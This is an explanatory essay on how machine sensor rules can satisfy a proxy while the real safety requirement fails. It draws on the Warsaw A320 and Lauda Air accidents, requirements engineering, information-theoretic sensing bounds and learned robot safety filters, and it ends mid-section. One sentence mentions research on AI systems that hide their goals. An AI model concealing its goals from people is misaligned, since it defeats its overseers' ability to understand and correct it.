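# Safety requirements expressed as sensor readings, and how a proxy for harm can be satisfied while people are harmed

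## What a safety requirement says and what a machine can read: the Warsaw landing of 1993

A safety requirement is a condition on the world that must hold, such as "no one suffers a burn" or "the lift doors open only at a floor". It holds or fails whether or not anything measures it. A machine, however, only receives readings, the values its sensors deliver (a temperature, a voltage, the state of a switch), and issues commands. Engineers therefore write a second condition that the machine can check, a sensor rule, which refers only to readings and commands. Because the two conditions concern different things, a machine can comply fully with its sensor rule while people get hurt. This problem occurs in aviation, robotics, driving and medicine, and in machine-learning systems that train to raise a score.

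Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, studies this gap most directly. Its standard account comes from *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave has since summed up the paper's position as the view that only the environment matters where requirements are concerned. A 2025 review, *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, uses their framework to advise that every term in a requirement should refer to something real in the place where the system will work.

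### Requirement, sensor rule, domain assumption

Zave and Jackson divide the world into the machine to be built and the environment that already exists. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. Its environment contains the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers. A few events and states, which Jackson calls shared phenomena, belong to both the machine and the environment. When a floor sensor switches on, for example, something changes in the shaft and a bit changes in the machine's memory. The machine has no direct access to the rest of the environment, which includes a passenger who gets tired of waiting and leaves.

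The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of definitions from the 1997 paper, uses grammar to separate the kinds of statement. A requirement is a wish that describes the environment as people want the machine to make it. A domain assumption is a claim of fact about the environment, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the machine. A specification is also a wish, but an engineer can implement it directly because it mentions only shared phenomena. A plainer name for this kind of specification is "sensor rule".

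Domain assumptions connect the other two. In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Given those two facts, a machine that reads one switch and controls one motor can stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, although it has no reading of the car's position. If a different brake lining let the car travel 12 inches, the same program would leave a step for people to trip on.

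The framework's central condition is short:

D, S ⊢ R

The requirement R must follow from the domain assumptions D and the sensor rule S together. Jackson, who writes E for D, insists that it must follow with no further knowledge of the environment. Any fact the argument needs must therefore appear in D, where someone can check whether it is true. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, illustrate this with a traffic light. The sensor rule is that crossing directions never show green together, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The requirement follows only if drivers obey the lights and their cars work. If a driver runs a red light, cars can collide even though the signal has followed its rule.

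For some requirements, no rule using the available sensors is adequate, and deciding which ones is a separate formal question. The difficulty at Warsaw was more ordinary, because the rule was sensible and the sensors worked, but an assumption in D that was true on nearly every landing did not hold this time.

### The landing of Lufthansa 2904

An airliner slows down on a runway mainly by using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing and sharply reduce its lift, which puts the aircraft's weight onto the wheels. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' airflow forward. Ground spoilers and thrust reversers are dangerous in flight, so the safety requirement is that they deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground.

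No sensor reads "on the ground". The Airbus A320 had an interlock instead, a mechanism that blocks an action until given readings are present. The Polish investigators' report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, gives the logic:

- The reversers, once the pilot selects them, deploy if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears are compressed. Compressing one takes a load of at least 6,300 kg.
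- The ground spoilers, once selected, extend on the same condition, or if the wheels of both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The wheel brakes have a separate condition: in their primary mode, the wheels at both gears must reach 80% of a computed reference speed.

The crew had no means of overriding the lock on spoilers and reversers.

On 14 September 1993 an A320 with 70 people on board approached Warsaw from Frankfurt as a weather front passed over the airport, bringing heavy rain. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, an abrupt change of wind along the flight path, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. By then the wind had shifted behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the operating limit of 10. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway high and fast, floated, and landed with its right wing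 low, a normal way to counter a crosswind.

| Seconds after first contact | Metres from runway threshold | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main gear touches, ground speed 170 knots |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,112 | Pilot sets the reverser levers to full |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main gear registers contact; the interlock releases |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers at full power |
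| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the end of the runway at 72 knots |

The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the interlock released. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres past the runway and caught fire. The training captain in the right-hand seat died on impact. One passenger lost consciousness, probably in part because of the smoke, and did not get out. Another 51 people were seriously injured.

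### The assumption that failed

The interlock relied on two assumptions. The first was that if both shock absorbers are compressed, the aircraft is on the ground. This assumption is needed to protect people in flight, and it held throughout the Warsaw landing. The second was that if the aircraft is on the ground, both shock absorbers are compressed. This one is needed to make the brakes available when the pilot needs them, and it was false for nine seconds.

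Clive Leyman, who had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, worked out why. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated the lift on the wings at each speed. The load on the landing gear is the aircraft's weight minus that lift. The aircraft weighed just under 59 tonnes. At 149 knots, its airspeed when the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes for the gear. Two shock absorbers at 6.3 tonnes each need 12.6. Even a landing with the wings level would therefore have left the interlock shut for about four seconds, until the speed fell to around 143 knots. The bank to the right added the rest. (The "contact" times in the flight record come from the same switches on the shock absorbers, so the left wheel may have brushed the runway earlier than the table suggests, with too little weight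 on it to register.)

The alternative condition for the spoilers did not help, because it relied on the wheels spinning up to speed as the aircraft rolled along the runway. The left wheel had little or no weight on it, and Leyman concludes that the tyres on the runway were aquaplaning, sliding on a film of water without gripping.

Warsaw is now the standard example in requirements courses, usually in a simplified version that goes back to Jackson. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, and Godfrey and colleagues both describe reverse thrust as depending on pulses from the wheels, with the faulty assumption that wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, names the same assumption, but only as a possible cause of the accident. The structure of the lesson is right, but the mechanism is not quite right, because the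 reverser logic in the University of Bielefeld transcript has no wheel-speed condition. For the reversers, the false assumption was about load, so an engineer who looked for a better wheel sensor would have been repairing the wrong part of D.

During those nine seconds, the sensor rule produced a false rejection, meaning the rule was violated although the requirement was satisfied. Deploying the reversers on that runway would have broken no safety requirement, but the interlock blocked them. Writing down only the "never in flight" half of the requirement would miss this harm, because the A320 met that half and the harm fell under the half about stopping.

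The opposite error is a false acceptance, where the sensor rule is satisfied although the requirement is violated. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The machine cannot detect that intention, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the brake can release when the driver does not intend to move.

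### How much the nine seconds mattered

The Polish investators put the crew's decisions first among the causes and listed the braking logic as a design feature that affected what the crew could do. Many outside observers put the logic first. Leyman built a numerical model of the landing to see how much each factor lengthened it. He had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values, but in the model the aircraft slowed to 70 knots at 2,828 m, close to the actual 2,830 m. The table gives the distance he calculated from the threshold to a complete stop, on an imaginary longer runway, when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

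| Single change | Distance to a stop (m) |
|---|---|
| None: the landing as it happened | 3,160 |
| Airspeed at 50 ft cut to 20 knots above normal | 2,700 |
| No delay to spoilers and brakes | 2,745 |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 |
| Tailwind cut to the 10-knot limit | 2,955 |
| No long float before touchdown | 3,035 |
| Normal height on approach | 3,055 |
| Manual instead of automatic braking limits | 3,145 |

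(Leyman's own table prints 3,610 m for the unchanged landing in one column and 3,160 m in the other. The first looks like a slip, since the next row is identical in both.)

Without the delay, the aircraft would have stopped about 55 m before the end of the 2,800 m runway, a small margin for a model with estimated inputs. Leyman's discussion credits a different logic with a stop at 2,510 m, but in his table that figure comes from a calculation that also removes the aquaplaning. When only one factor is changed at a time, the figures show that the delay lengthened the landing by about 415 m and the excess airspeed by about 460 m.

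Those two numbers should not be added, because the speed caused much of the delay. At higher speed, the wings carry more of the aircraft's weight, leaving less to compress the shock absorbers. Leyman calculates that a landing at the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual would have needed 2,690 m, counting only the effect of the lower ground speed. The distance drops to 2,225 m if one also counts that the slower aircraft, with its wings level, would have compressed both shock absorbers at once. So the interlock made a fast landing much longer than its speed alone would have.

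According to Leyman, the logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 knots above it in windshear, which left a margin of 3 knots in gusty air. Airbus's manual allowed 15. At 50 feet above the Warsaw runway, the aircraft was flying 29 knots above the normal approach speed.

### Lauda Air 004 and the price of a looser rule

An obvious fix is to require less evidence of landing, for instance from only one main gear and the nose gear, which is how the larger Airbus A330 and A340 work, according to Leyman. Requiring fewer readings makes the lock less likely to stay closed after the aircraft has landed, but more likely to open in the air. An accident two years before Warsaw had shown how dangerous it is for a reverser to deploy in flight.

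On 26 May 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 bound for Vienna was climbing out of Bangkok. Fifteen minutes into the flight, at about 24,700 feet and 78% of the speed of sound, the co-pilot said that a thrust reverser had deployed. The cockpit recording ends 29 seconds later, with sounds that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee's *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993) attributes to the aircraft breaking up. All 223 people on board died.

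Until then the industry had thought pilots could manage a reverser deploying in flight. The FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, the US aviation regulator's history of the case, lists more than 100 reported in-flight reversals on large transport aircraft without a controllability problem. The 767's certification test deployed a reverser at 220 knots with the engine idling, on the assumption that low speed was the worst case. But the engines of newer aircraft sat closer to the front edge of the wing. At high speed and high power, the reversed air flowed over the top of the wing and removed about a quarter of the lift on that side. The pilots would have needed to apply full corrective control within four to six seconds.

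On the Lauda aircraft, switches that distinguish ground from air normally kept a hydraulic valve shut in flight, so that the reverser had no pressure to move it. Nobody found that those switches had misread, so the accident should not be classed as false acceptance by a ground sensor. Boeing had, however, added a second protective feature. If a sensor detected that a reverser sleeve had crept out of its stowed position, the system opened that same valve in flight to push the sleeve back, which removed one of two barriers while the correction lasted. The investigators showed in tests that an electrical fault at that moment could briefly turn the other valve towards "deploy", but they never established that this had happened.

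Regulators responded only with stricter locks. In August 1991 the FAA ordered airlines to deactivate the reversers on 767s with any of three engine types, then allowed them back into use after inspections or modifications. In 1994 it addressed older engine versions with an additional "synch-lock" to prevent uncommanded deployment. AIN's *FAA Advisory Circular Addresses Unwanted Reverse Thrust* (2024) describes new guidance to manufacturers, which follows amended rules requiring safety assessments of the systems involved.

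Adjusting a single threshold makes an accident like Warsaw less likely and one like Lauda more likely, or the reverse. The changes after Warsaw, which Leyman knew only from informal contacts, mostly avoided this problem. Lufthansa temporarily advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather. Less flap means less lift at a given speed, so more weight reaches the wheels and the old assumption becomes true sooner. Airbus introduced logic that removes part of the lift immediately on touchdown, while leaving the aircraft able to abandon the landing and climb away. This loosens a rule, but for a mild action that the crew can recover from, and it helps compress the landing gear, which must happen before the full spoilers and reversers can deploy.

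### Proxies, and three ways for a reading to mislead

Compression of the shock absorbers is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the harm or condition that matters. Compression stands in for the aircraft being on the ground, which in turn stands in for being able to open a reverser without hurting anyone. Either substitution can fail, and the two can fail in different circumstances that call for different repairs.

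Sometimes the sensor fails because a switch sticks, a wire breaks, or ice blocks an airspeed probe, as on Air France 447 in 2009. The reading then doesn't match the quantity the sensor is meant to measure. Fitting several sensors and comparing their readings is a good remedy.

That remedy would not have helped at Warsaw. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable. The switches correctly registered that the left shock absorber was not compressed, and ten more switches on the same leg would have given the same reading. When a sensor works but measures the wrong thing, the solution is either to measure a different quantity or, as with the flaps, to change something in the world that restores the link.

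The last situation arises when someone or something has influenced the reading. Easterbrook describes a door that should admit only authorised people. The lock cannot detect whether someone is authorised, so it checks a password, on the assumption that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. This may work well enough in an office. In a care home, residents forget their passwords and so share them, and the lock opens for anyone who enters a valid one. The keypad works, and a password was a reasonable proxy for authority when the designers chose it, but it stopped being one because people needed to get through the door.

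## How to tell whether sensors can decide a safety requirement

Domain assumptions limit what can happen around a machine, but they still allow many possibilities. A plate on a counter may be hot or cold, and an aircraft may be flying or rolling. A history is one complete course of events that the assumptions allow. Each history produces one sequence of sensor readings and either meets the requirement or violates it. The readings can decide the requirement if and only if any two histories with the same readings either both meet it or both violate it.

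In symbols, let W be the set of histories, obs(w) the readings that history w produces, and R the set of histories that meet the requirement. The readings decide R if and only if, for every w and w′ in W:

obs(w) = obs(w′) implies (w ∈ R ⇔ w′ ∈ R)

A sensor rule uses only the readings, so it gives the same answer for any two histories that produce the same readings. If one of those histories meets the requirement and the other violates it, every sensor rule is wrong about one of them. If no such pair exists, the histories that produce a given set of readings either all meet the requirement or all violate it, so a rule can give the correct answer for all of them.

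One pair of histories is therefore enough to show that a set of sensors cannot decide a safety requirement, if the readings are the same in both but the requirement calls for different actions. At Warsaw, the aircraft's shock absorbers were not both compressed during its first nine seconds on the runway, and they are not compressed in cruise either. Logic that used only whether both were compressed could not have released the reversers on the runway and kept them locked in cruise.

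Engineers can get rid of a troublesome pair without fitting a sensor, by adding a domain assumption that excludes one of the histories, but safety then depends on the assumption being true. Sometimes the machine can separate the pair by acting, as a driver tests an icy road by touching the brake. (Other actions alter the readings and leave the danger as it was.)

### The safe-side rule

Most sensors fail this test for some readings. Suppose a kitchen robot may hand over a plate only if the plate is at 72 °C or below, and its thermometer is accurate to within 3 °C. A reading of 71 °C can come from a plate at 70 °C, which meets the requirement, or from one at 74 °C, which doesn't. So the readings do not decide the requirement, but the robot can still avoid handing over a plate that is too hot.

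A safe-side rule accepts a reading only if every history that could have produced it meets the requirement. When the thermometer reads y, the plate's true temperature lies between y − 3 and y + 3. The plate could be as hot as y + 3, so the rule accepts the reading when y + 3 ≤ 72, which means a reading of 69 °C or less.

As long as the thermometer stays within its stated accuracy, this rule never falsely accepts a plate. It is also the most permissive rule with that property, because any reading above 69 °C could come from a plate above 72 °C. The rule always accepts plates at 66 °C or below, but it can falsely reject plates between 66 °C and 72 °C.

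The safe-side rule accepts no readings if every possible reading could have come from a history that violates the requirement. This happens with an ordinary camera if a hot plate and a cold one can look identical, and with a thermometer whose error has no upper limit. Engineers often model sensor noise as a bell curve, which gives an error of any size some probability, so no reading strictly rules out a hot plate. They then have to allow a small probability of violation. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a plate just over 72 °C would read 69 °C or less about 2.3% of the time.

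When the rule accepts nothing, a better sensor or a change to the world may help. For example, if the robot's plate warmer physically cannot exceed 65 °C and nothing else heats the plates, every history meets the requirement and the robot doesn't need a thermometer.

All of this assumes that rejecting is harmless. Keeping a plate back hurts nobody, but keeping the reversers shut at Warsaw contributed to a crash. Where both choices can do harm, the machine needs at least one action for each reading that is safe in every history that could have produced that reading. This can be easier than deciding the requirement, since one cautious action may be safe in all the histories, but it can also be impossible, as the pair from Warsaw shows.

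### Rules that extend over time

Many requirements concern a stretch of time, such as "the plate never exceeds the limit while someone holds it". Signal temporal logic, which the computer scientists Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a notation for writing such rules about measured signals. It adds operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), each with a time window. The rule that a thermometer must read 69 °C or less throughout the first three seconds becomes:

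G[0,3] (y ≤ 69)

Each rule also has a robustness value, which is positive when the signal satisfies the rule with some margin and negative when it violates the rule. For a simple limit, the value is the distance to the limit. "Always" takes the smallest distance in the window and "eventually" takes the largest. If the thermometer reads 64, 66, 68 and 67 °C at one-second intervals, the distances to the 69 °C limit are 5, 3, 1 and 2, so the robustness of this rule is 1 °C.

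Robustness connects to the safe-side rule. Measured against the real limit of 72 °C, the same readings have a robustness of 4 °C. This exceeds the thermometer's maximum error of 3 °C, so the plate was within the limit at all four moments. Showing that it also stayed within the limit between readings requires another domain assumption, about how fast its temperature can change. The plate was at 71 °C or below at each reading, so if its temperature can change by at most 2 °C per second, it cannot have passed 72 °C between readings. If the temperature can change faster, the plate could have exceeded the limit between readings even though all four were good.

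Even perfect sensors can't decide every requirement, because their record is always finite. A finite record can refute a requirement of the form "never X", because once X has happened nothing later can undo it, but it can't refute "eventually Y", because Y might still happen after the record ends. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, who gave the standard analysis in 1985, called the first kind a safety property and the second a liveness property, and proved that every property of an endless run is a combination of the two.

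An interlock can enforce only requirements that something never happen, because it works by blocking the step that would complete a violation. Engineers therefore put deadlines on things that must happen. No observation can prove that "the spoilers eventually extend" was violated, but "the spoilers extend within two seconds of touchdown" fails at a definite moment. The deadline does not help if the sensor readings do not show touchdown, because the machine then cannot determine when the two seconds begin.

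### How much a sensor can contribute

The indistinguishability test gives a yes or no, which is too coarse for a noisy sensor that is right most of the time. Information theory supplies a measure of degree. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A hazard present one time in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because guessing "absent" is nearly always right. The mutual information between X and a reading Y is the average reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from knowing Y:

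I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between the reading and X is zero when the two are unrelated. It equals H(X), the requirement's full entropy, when the reading determines X, as it does for readings that pass the indistinguishability test. Because mutual information is an average, a sensor can score well on it and still miss a rare and dangerous case.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) uses mutual information to bound what any controller can achieve with a given sensor. It mentions the dispute over whether self-driving cars can manage with cameras alone, as Tesla holds, or need the wider range of sensors that Waymo uses. A bound that covers all programs could settle this, but testing one program can't, because a better program might do better with the same cameras.

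Their bound for a single decision starts from q, the best average reward a robot can get while ignoring its sensor, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sensor carries I bits about the state of the world, the best average reward p with the sensor must satisfy:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left side measures how far p is from q, and the sensor's information limits that difference. With no information, p cannot exceed q. If a robot succeeds half the time without its sensor, and the sensor carries 0.1 bits, no controller can succeed more than about 68% of the time. For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound repeatedly, working backwards from the last step.

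The paper's first example is a standard puzzle in which a robot must reach a goal without falling into lava. Five cells lie in a row: cell 1, cell 2, the goal, cell 4 and the lava. The robot starts in any cell except the lava, with equal probability, and can move left or right. If it moves left from cell 1, it stays where it is, and it can never leave the goal or the lava. At each of five time steps, it earns a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere.

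A robot that ignores its sensor can do well by going left, then right, then right again.

| Starting cell | Position at the five steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, goal, goal | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 2, goal, goal | 2.3 |
| Goal | goal throughout | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4, goal, goal, goal, goal | 4.1 |

The blind plan averages 3.425. When the sensor returns pure noise, no plan can average more than 3.5, so the blind plan is within 0.075 of the best possible. A perfect sensor would raise the average to 4.1, because a robot starting in cell 1 or 2 could skip the detour to the left. The blind plan never enters the lava, so the sensor can only make the robot faster here. The robot can therefore meet the requirement "never touch the lava" even when the readings reveal nothing about its position.

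Most tasks have no such plan. In a second example, a robot had to position itself under a falling ball without knowing which way the ball would drift. A standard controller's performance stayed below the bound at every noise level, as it must, and fell with increasing noise much as the bound did.

The third example is the closest to a safety requirement. A robot faces six randomly placed pillars and picks one of ten paths using a depth sensor, which measures distance along rays. The reward is the probability of getting through without a collision. With five rays, the calculated upper limit on the reward was 0.79, at 95% confidence. A neural network using fifty rays got through about 86% of the time. So no software can make a robot with five rays as safe as one using that network, and the five-ray robot will collide in at least a fifth of such rooms.

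A result like this can rule out a sensor, but a high limit doesn't prove that a sensor is adequate. The calculation also assumes an accurate model of the sensor's errors, which is one more domain assumption. It concerns the average room, whereas a safe-side rule covers the worst.

### A tighter bound from 2026

The 2022 bound is often loose because it measures the sensor's information on a robot that is not using the sensor. A position reading removes a lot of uncertainty about a car with nobody steering, which could end up almost anywhere, but little about a well-steered car, which stays near its route. For a simple position sensor with bell-curve noise, one reading carries at most ½ log₂(1 + v/n) bits, where v is the variance of the car's position and n is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, a reading gives up to 3.3 bits when the car's position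 has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and at most half a bit when steering reduces that to 1 metre.

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, turn this into a better bound. They work with costs, so their result is a floor that no controller can get below. The Gibbs variational principle, which comes from statistical mechanics, compares the real system with an imaginary one whose readings have no connection to its state. For any β > 0:

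average cost ≥ F(β) − I/β

F(β) is the "free energy", a weighted average of the costs in the imaginary system, with extra weight on low-cost outcomes, and I is the total information from the sensor. A controller that keeps the cost low must keep the system close to its target. This limits I, which raises the floor. Pacelli and Theodorou prove that the two constraints agree at exactly one cost.

In a simple linear problem with a known best cost, the new floor was over half of that cost at moderate sensor noise and over 80% of it at high noise. The older method could not handle this problem because it needs bounded costs and a finite list of actions. Another test used a simulated car following a figure of eight, with a sensor for position but none for heading. At low noise, the floor was about 10% of the cost that a standard controller achieved. Computing the floor from the uncontrolled car's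 information gave a negative number, which is useless for a cost that can't be negative. The new method is a clear improvement, but with good sensors it still leaves a wide range of costs in which nobody knows whether the hardware or the software is at fault.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Everything so far assumes that someone has said exactly which histories violate the requirement. Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that for harm in general nobody can. Young first posted the argument in January 2025. The current version of that paper, *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, has a new title and a different subject, the difference between AI systems that hide their goals and systems that have misunderstood them. The argument about harm now appears in Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations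 for AI Safety*. It has four premises:

1. There is a truth about whether harm occurs, represented by a random variable O.
2. This truth is external to the AI system's specification, I. Philosophical work on meaning suggests that concepts such as harm don't reduce to a set of rules.
3. Harm is ambiguous or depends on context, so H(O) > 0.
4. Processing data cannot add information about O that the data did not contain (the "data processing inequality").

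Therefore, I(O;I) < H(O). The specification always carries less information about the concept than the concept contains, no matter which algorithm is used or how much data it receives.

The third and fourth premises do not support that strict inequality. Entropy above zero means only that the answer varies from case to case. Whether a plate is above 72 °C also varies, yet a perfect thermometer can always determine it. The data processing inequality shows that the specification's information is at most H(O), which allows the two to be equal. The argument therefore depends on the second premise. If "external" means only that harm exists independently of the machine, then temperature is external too, and the conclusion fails. If it means that no specification could ever determine harm, the premise already contains the conclusion.

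The conclusion may still be true of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) calls philosophers' attempts to define harm a mess. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, does give a formal definition, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests putting a similar one into safety specifications. Under that definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. This is precise, but the definition takes the default level as given, so someone still has to resolve the ambiguity by choosing that number. For example, a patient who recovers more slowly than usual, but faster than without treatment, is worse off than the default if the default is the usual recovery, and better off if it is no treatment.

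Harm is harder to sense when its definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, because sensors can only record what did happen. Richens and colleagues show that definitions based only on what did happen fail to identify harmful actions in some situations. For example, two patients can have identical records even though the drug hurt one of them and the other would have declined anyway. Deciding whether the drug did harm therefore requires domain assumptions about causes.

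### Preventing harm without predicting it exactly

Even if Young's inequality holds for some harm, that does not imply that a machine must sometimes cause the harm, because a safe-side rule can prevent violations while carrying little information about them.

Suppose the kitchen robot's plates arrive at 60, 71, 80 or 90 °C, equally often, and its thermometer reads 2 °C high, which is within its tolerance. The rule "accept 69 °C or less" passes the plates at 60 °C and rejects the rest, including the acceptable ones at 71 °C. Half of the plates are too hot, so the entropy of the violation is 1 bit. The rule's verdict carries only 0.31 bits of information about the violation, even though the rule rejects every plate that is too hot.

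A second rule accepts every acceptable plate but also accepts one in fifty of those that are too hot. Its verdict carries 0.93 bits, and one plate in a hundred reaches somebody too hot. Young proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) to measure how well a system's specification matches what people mean. By that measure, the second rule is three times as good as the first. The measure counts both kinds of error, although only false acceptances cause burns.

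Young's argument is persuasive where no useful safe side exists. A temperature limit works because heat burns happen only above some temperature, and engineers can set the limit below it with some margin. Nobody knows how to write a rule that excludes every misleading statement and still leaves a chatbot much to say. A safe-side rule also covers only the harms that someone thought to include. For example, a plate that meets a temperature limit at 40 °C can still injure someone if it falls on their foot.

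Young's own answer is to limit what machines can physically do, through bounds on speed, force and reach that operate independently of the software. In the terms used here, such bounds remove histories from W, which can make a safe-side rule accept more. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips on current regardless of the software's goal. Current is also a proxy, since a household breaker rated at 16 amperes protects the wiring from fire but does not trip at a tenth of an ampere, which can kill if it passes through the chest.

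### Proving that a system meets its specification

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, accept that people must write specifications and ask how to make powerful AI systems obey them. They propose that an AI system produce code together with a formal proof that the code meets a specification, and that the hardware run only code with a valid proof. Nobody would then need to trust the system that wrote the code. Finding a proof can mean searching an enormous number of possibilities, but checking one is quick, and a checker for the proof language MetaMath takes only 300 lines of Python.

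Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered the last two steps the hard ones and expected AI to take them over. AI systems have since become very good at both, so critics' main objections now concern the specification and the link between the proof and the world.

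Zave and Jackson's condition, D, S ⊢ R, shows where that link is. A proof checker can confirm that R follows from D and S, but not that D is true. When engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, their proofs covered faults in the program, but not the physical landing or the possibility of a defective transistor.

The more ambitious a safety requirement is, the harder it is to decide with sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine AI systems that design a biological molecule only if it is "provably safe for humans". Critics answer that a proof would need a model of what the molecule does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the state of the body that the molecule enters.

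Defenders reply that a proof does not have to simulate anything. Consider a mass on a frictionless spring. Its energy E never changes, so it can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, where k is the spring's stiffness. This is a safe-side argument, because it bounds the danger for every possible motion, for all time, without predicting where the mass will be. Defenders add that engineers can design systems to allow such arguments, so it doesn't matter that the arguments fail for most existing systems. This is persuasive for locks, chips and motors, but much weaker for a virus in a human body, which nobody designed to be easy to analyse.

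The other reply is that the useful specifications are narrower. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. The machine has the sequence it is about to make, so its readings can decide this requirement. But the list is a proxy for danger, and if the machine made a new pathogen missing from the list, that would be a false acceptance even though the proof was valid. Limiting the machine to sequences already known to be harmless would avoid this error, but it would also block most new research.

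Computer security has the same gap. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. The care-home door in Easterbrook's example could provably meet that specification while residents shared the password.

Finally, a proof describes a design, so someone must still establish that the buyer's machine matches it, that the factory introduced no defect and that nobody has altered the device since. Supporters of provable hardware propose chips that erase their secret keys when anyone tampers with them, but a chip can detect tampering only through a sensor.

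## A robot that could not see heat: the wax-melting experiment

The kitchen robot in the last section had a thermometer and a one-line rule. Many robots have only cameras and learn the effects of their actions from recordings, so nobody writes their sensor rule by hand. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested such a robot on a hazard that a colour camera shows poorly. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax at or below 72 °C. It lifted the pan off the plate in all 20 trials when it had both a colour camera and an infrared camera, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

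### How a safety filter works inside a world model

In conventional robotics an engineer chooses the quantities that describe the situation, such as position, speed and temperature, and writes equations for how they change. A world model is a learned substitute, which predicts what a robot will observe after its actions. A safety filter is a controller that overrides another controller's action when it predicts a violation. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) put the two together, and the wax robot used their method:

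1. An encoder compresses each camera image, together with what came before it, into a list of numbers (544 of them for the wax robot). Roboticists call this list a latent state.
2. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. Repeating this produces an imagined future, up to 16 steps long in this case.
3. A failure classifier, trained on recordings labelled safe or unsafe, gives each latent state a score. Negative scores mean a violation.
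4. A safety value estimates the lowest score the robot will meet if it takes the proposed action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.
5. If that value is at or below a threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action with a fallback action, the one that has the highest value.

In symbols, with z for the latent state, a for the action, ℓ for the classifier's score and a prime for the next step:

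Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

As in the robustness of an "always" rule, taking the minimum means that one bad moment is enough to make the whole course of action bad.

A filter of this kind intervenes as late as it safely can. Suppose the wax warms by 2 °C per step on the hotplate, and by another 1 °C in the step after the arm lifts it. At 68 °C, leaving the pan for one more step and then lifting it gives a peak of 71 °C. The smallest margin is 1 °C, so the filter lets the pan stay. At 70 °C, waiting another step would give a peak of 73 °C and a smallest margin of −1 °C, so the filter lifts the pan at once, which keeps the peak to 71 °C.

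These calculations all use the latent state, so they rely on the domain assumption that it contains whatever determines safety. An engineer who includes temperature in the equations but has no thermometer at least knows that the value is uncertain. A learned latent state may contain nothing that corresponds to temperature. Kim and colleagues describe this as the difference between known unknowns and unknown unknowns.

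When a camera can see the hazard, the assumption is reasonable and the filters work well. Nakamura and colleagues used theirs to keep a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, which is hard to describe in equations but easy to recognise in a picture. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify the forbidden outcome with a photograph, such as one of sweets lying in one part of a table. In tests that replayed 30 recorded sweeps pushing objects towards the forbidden area, its filter kept the objects from coming too close more than 98% of the time. In a simulated driving task, the image-based fallback avoided the forbidden zone 91% of the time when it started from positions where safety was possible, against 96% for a fallback given the car's exact position and heading.

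### What went wrong with the wax

Kim and colleagues trained their world models on 180 recordings in which an operator moved the pan straight up and down. In the trials, the ordinary controller held the pan on the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened. The researchers labelled a moment unsafe when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

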